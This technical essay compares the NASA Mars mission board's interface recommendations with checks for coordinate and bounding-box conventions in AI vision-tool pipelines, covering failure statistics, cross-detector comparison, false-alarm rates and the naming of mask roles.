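Chen and colleagues traced 30% of the system's failures to this stage. That is a share of the failures, not of all questions, so it does not support their inference that the model gets this stage right about 70% of the time. If the failures came from MMSI-Bench, where the system got 52.4% of questions wrong, errors at this stage led to wrong answers on only about 16% of the questions. Using a person's frames recovered just 1.9 points, so many of the questions that failed at this stage were probably difficult for other reasons too.

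A further 25% of the failures came from errors in the model's calculation code, often a missing coordinate transformation. In such cases, the agent may have declared the right frame and then failed to use it. In an earlier version of the system, giving the model a fixed library of verified formulas raised accuracy slightly, from 36.8% to 38.7%. For boxes, the equivalent would be one tested conversion function that the agent always calls instead of writing its own.

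### What the Board recommended

NASA's Board wrote its recommendations for Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land within weeks. Several concern interfaces, and most have a counterpart in a pipeline of vision tools.

| Recommendation | Counterpart in a tool pipeline | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Audit all data passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance with the specification | Compare each tool's output with its declared convention, using a known image | A tool that declares pixels and returns thousandths |
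| Test the landing procedures from end to end | Run a whole request on a known image and inspect the edited result | Two tools that each work but disagree |
| Have the technical users of ground software sign off on it | Have whoever maintains the receiving tool approve the sender's output | A convention that the sender's developer never thought to mention |
| Compare the main navigation method with others | Compare the box with one from an unrelated detector | A wrong box that passes every check on its form |
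| Review new and reused software for correct data transfer | Repeat the tests when a model or bridging script changes | A conversion that an upgrade has made wrong |

The compliance audit most directly addresses the root cause. It would have required somebody to take a thruster firing of known size and check whether the figure in the file was in newton-seconds. Rereading the specification would not have been enough, because it was correct.

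For the end-to-end test, the Board singled out a file that would give the lander its position and speed just before it entered the atmosphere. The Board wanted engineers to check the coordinate transformations behind the file, then simulate sending it and the lander's descent to the ground, perhaps more than once with different values. Tests of a vision agent should likewise use varied images.

Sign-off is harder to transfer to vision agents, because the developer of a public detector may not know who will use its bounding boxes. Only the agent's builder can approve the connection. If the agent chooses its tools during a task, even the builder may not know about the connection in advance, and an automatic test has to replace sign-off.

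Comparison with an independent method needs a rule for disagreements. The orbiter's navigators had conflicting solutions for its trajectory and never resolved them. The Board noted that additional kinds of tracking data might increase the uncertainty of the lander's estimated path. It recommended that an independent team process these data, and that the project agree on firm "go no-go" criteria for its contingency plans. A vision agent could have a similar rule, such as not editing a photograph if two detectors' boxes have an IoU below 0.5. The comparison works only if each box goes through its own conversion, because boxes converted by the same faulty function will overlap in the wrong place.

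There is little evidence on how well the recommendations worked. NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during landing on December 3, 1999, 23 days after the Board's report. Investigators thought the lander's software had most likely mistaken a jolt from its unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early, an error that an audit of units would not have caught.

### False alarms, computing time and role names

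How disruptive a check is depends mostly on when it runs. A test with a drawn image runs once for each version of a tool, and a false alarm takes up some of a developer's time. A validator runs during every task, so its false alarms can interrupt users. If a pipeline has four hand-offs between tools and a validator wrongly rejects 2% of the correct results at each, the validator will stop nearly 8% of tasks in which nothing was wrong (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08).

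Tiwari and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to a failed check by stopping, making a new plan or switching to another tool. That requires somebody to have prepared an alternative, and only 9% of the servers in their audit declared one. Their validators are prototypes, and they did not measure how much computing time these add. Comparing two labels or the sizes of two images should take almost no computation. Running a second detector roughly doubles the computation needed for detection. The two-stage method of Chen and colleagues takes up to 15 turns per question, so it also needs more computation than a direct answer.

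It would make sense to match the strictness of a check to the harm a wrong output could cause. If an agent suggests a colour for a car, the user can check the result by looking at it. An independent measurement is easier to justify when the agent measures a lesion or clicks a payment button, even if it raises some false alarms.

Agreeing on names for coordinate systems should be fairly easy, because each name can stand for an exact rule about origin, axis order, scale and image version. Two developers can settle any dispute by drawing a rectangle on the image. Roles have no such exact definition. For example, `object_mask` could mean only the visible pixels of a car or its full outline, including the part behind a lamp post. It is also unclear whether the mask includes the car's shadow.

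A short list of roles would hide these differences by giving different masks the same name. A longer list would separate them, but developers would choose between similar names inconsistently, and an agent might reject a usable mask because it was labeled `vehicle_mask` instead of the name the agent expected. When the name leaves doubt, a developer can run the segmenter on a picture of a car with a strong shadow and check whether the mask includes the shadow.
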